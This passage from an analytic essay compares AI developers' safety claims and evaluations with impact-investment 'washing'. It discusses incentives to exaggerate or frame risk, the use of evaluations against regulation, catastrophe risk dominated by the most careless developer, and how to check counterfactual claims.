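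Uljan Sharka, founder of the European AI company Domyn, makes the accusation in its strongest form. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology had stopped improving and that developers had trained their models to produce the frightening behaviour. In his view, the warnings prop up the companies' valuations before they sell shares and give them time to build AI that lives up to its advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears are real and come from private tests of models that Sharka has never seen.

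Sharka's claim that progress has stopped is wrong. METR, working inside Anthropic, judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to dismiss as marketing, because it happened to a real company. Sharka has a commercial interest too, because Domyn competes with the American developers and gains if customers think those developers exaggerate.

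His point about incentives still holds, because a warning can be sincere, well founded and good for the share price. In their reply, the companies also ask the public to trust tests it cannot see, as fund managers do when they call their impact data proprietary. Outside assessors help with this problem. METR saw Anthropic's private evidence and thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold, so at least some of the concern does not depend on Anthropic's word.

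Another clue is whether a warning costs the developer money. OpenAI gave up sales, at least for a time, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a warning next to the price list in a launch announcement costs nothing and may attract customers. Detail matters too, because someone could check a claim like "This model found 12 serious flaws in a test network in an hour", while "we are frightened by what we have built" mostly expresses a feeling.

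Funds have a milder version of the same temptation. A manager can exaggerate the harm from open fires, which makes every new stove look more valuable. But that harm comes from something the fund wants to replace, not from its own product.

Exaggerating a model's danger is closer to AI-washing than to safety-washing. It makes it harder to check whether a claimant's errors tend to serve its interests, because a developer may want its model to look weak in a safety document and alarming in a presentation to investors. A reader needs to know the document's purpose to judge which errors would help the developer.

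### Lawmakers and staff

Impact funds mainly want to attract investors, many of whom pay little attention to how much good a fund does. AI developers also want to persuade lawmakers, who can restrict what they build, and the engineers they depend on.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety work can serve this second purpose. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 analysis of two ways companies reduce the burden of law. A company can avoid an existing law, as the makers of file-sharing software tried to avoid copyright, or it can try to influence future law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI evaluations can serve the same goal as lobbying. In their account, companies present evaluation as a young science that industry understands best, which encourages lawmakers to accept voluntary "if-then" commitments instead of binding rules.

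In a 2023 submission, OpenAI told the American government that it should focus on maturing "nascent" testing methods. In 2024, Dario Amodei, responding for Anthropic to SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law, wrote that the immaturity of AI evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The companies had a fair point, because the tests were immature, as the model reports of 2025 confirmed, and a law that locked in a bad test could have done harm. Yew and Judge argue that a protective technology can also shape regulation in its owner's favour. They do not claim that evaluations are useless or necessarily differ from what companies say about them. Their argument fits the statements they quote, but a sincere expert who thought the tests too weak for a law would have written much the same thing. Amodei has since asked for rules that could block the training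 of some models, which doesn't fit a simple account of companies trying to keep regulators away.

Their argument still exposes a gap in the other checks. Yew and Judge distinguish washing, which exaggerates or hides an effect, from framing, which draws attention to some facts and away from others. A developer could publish an accurate report of a well-run test and still leave lawmakers with the impression that the problem is under control and no law is needed. Checking the numbers would not reveal a fault, because they would all be correct.

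Comparing what the company tells different audiences works better. If it tells lawmakers that its tests are too immature to support a legal limit, it should not tell customers that the same tests show the risk to be very low. The company could reconcile the two statements by showing that it relies on other evidence, or that a law would need a more exact test than the company's own decision does. Otherwise it is changing its assessment of the tests to suit its interests. Readers can also ask what would make the tests mature enough for a law, since without a stated standard the company could repeat its objection indefinitely.

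Impact investors, like AI developers, sometimes try to influence public policy. Supporters of the Utah preschool bond wanted to persuade the state to pay for preschool, and the state later did. Their success added a public programme that officials could then evaluate. But if an AI developer persuades lawmakers that its own precautions are enough, nobody outside the company may have the right to check them.

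Staff are also an audience for safety claims. An engineer with several job offers may accept lower pay from the developer she thinks is most careful, much as people accept lower pay at a charity. Employees are harder to mislead about work they see for themselves, and C-Quest's employees exposed its false data. But an engineer who improves programming tools at a large AI company may know no more than the public about whether the bioweapon filters are on. A developer's ability to attract thousands of staff is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, while a specific complaint from someone on the relevant team is worth taking seriously.

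### Harms that one developer can cause for everyone

A stove fund that achieves nothing doesn't undo what other funds achieve. If two funds each save 8,400 tonnes of wood and a third saves none, the total is still 16,800 tonnes. But a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could outweigh the care taken by all the others, so the public's risk depends heavily on the most careless company.

In an invented example, nine careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a tenth developer has a 10% chance. For simplicity, the risks are independent.

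| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nine careful developers and one careless one | 10.8% |
| The nine careful developers become perfectly safe | 10.0% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 5.9% |

Each careful developer could truthfully report that its own risk was very low, but together their reports would give a completely wrong impression of the danger because they would leave out the risk from a careless developer. Adding up funds' results can overstate the total, as when four backers each claim the same wood, but a single fund could not destroy everything the others have achieved.

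This difference is smaller for everyday harms. If one company's chatbot gives sensible advice to a person in distress, that person benefits even if a rival's chatbot gives bad advice. A fund's failures can also harm others. When a company buys a carbon credit that represents no real reduction instead of cutting its own emissions, the tonne it still emits cancels out a tonne that another project really saved. But the damage cannot exceed the tonnes written on the credits, while nobody can put a similar limit on the worst AI accidents.

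The danger from careless rivals also gives developers an argument for building powerful models themselves. They say that if advanced AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful companies to be among the leaders. A careful leader may attract customers and researchers who would otherwise have gone to a careless rival, and may set standards that others copy. By this argument, a company can reduce total risk even though its own models add some.

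The argument is reasonable, and it is also a claim about a baseline:

effect on risk = risk with the developer − risk without it

The same conduct by a careful company can lower or raise the total risk, depending on what would have happened without it. Suppose the risk is 4% with the company among the leaders. If a careless company would otherwise have taken its place and moved just as fast, the risk might have been 6%, so the careful company lowered it by two percentage points. But its money, talent and products may also have pushed rivals to hurry. If they would otherwise have moved more slowly and had more time for safeguards, the risk might have been only 3%, so the careful company raised it by one point.

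A fund deserves less credit for a good outcome if someone else would have made the same investment, so its managers have a reason to play down that possibility. AI developers have the opposite incentive. Claiming that someone else would have built the same system reduces their blame for something dangerous, so they have a reason to claim it more often than the evidence supports.

Evaluators cannot test the claim as they tested the therapy at Rikers Island, where they had a comparison group of 19-year-olds who passed through the jail in the same period without the therapy. There is only one AI industry, so they have no comparable industry without the developer. The developer has also changed how its rivals behave, so their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they would have done without it.

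Outsiders can check some of the steps, though. If the developer displaces less careful companies by taking their customers, sales records should show that many of its customers switched from those companies rather than using AI for the first time. If the developer says that it follows the frontier without pushing it forward, release dates and test scores should show that rivals usually reached the same capabilities first. If the developer influences rivals by setting an example, they should adopt its practices after it does, and wouldn't have adopted them anyway.

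The recent arrangements for outside assessors show how difficult even that last step is. According to Mowshowitz, Altman promised access for embedded assessors in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic, which looks like a careful company raising its rival's standards. But when OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI would have let in the same four assessors because of the accord alone, Anthropic's example made no difference to that decision, though it may still deserve credit if it influenced the accord.
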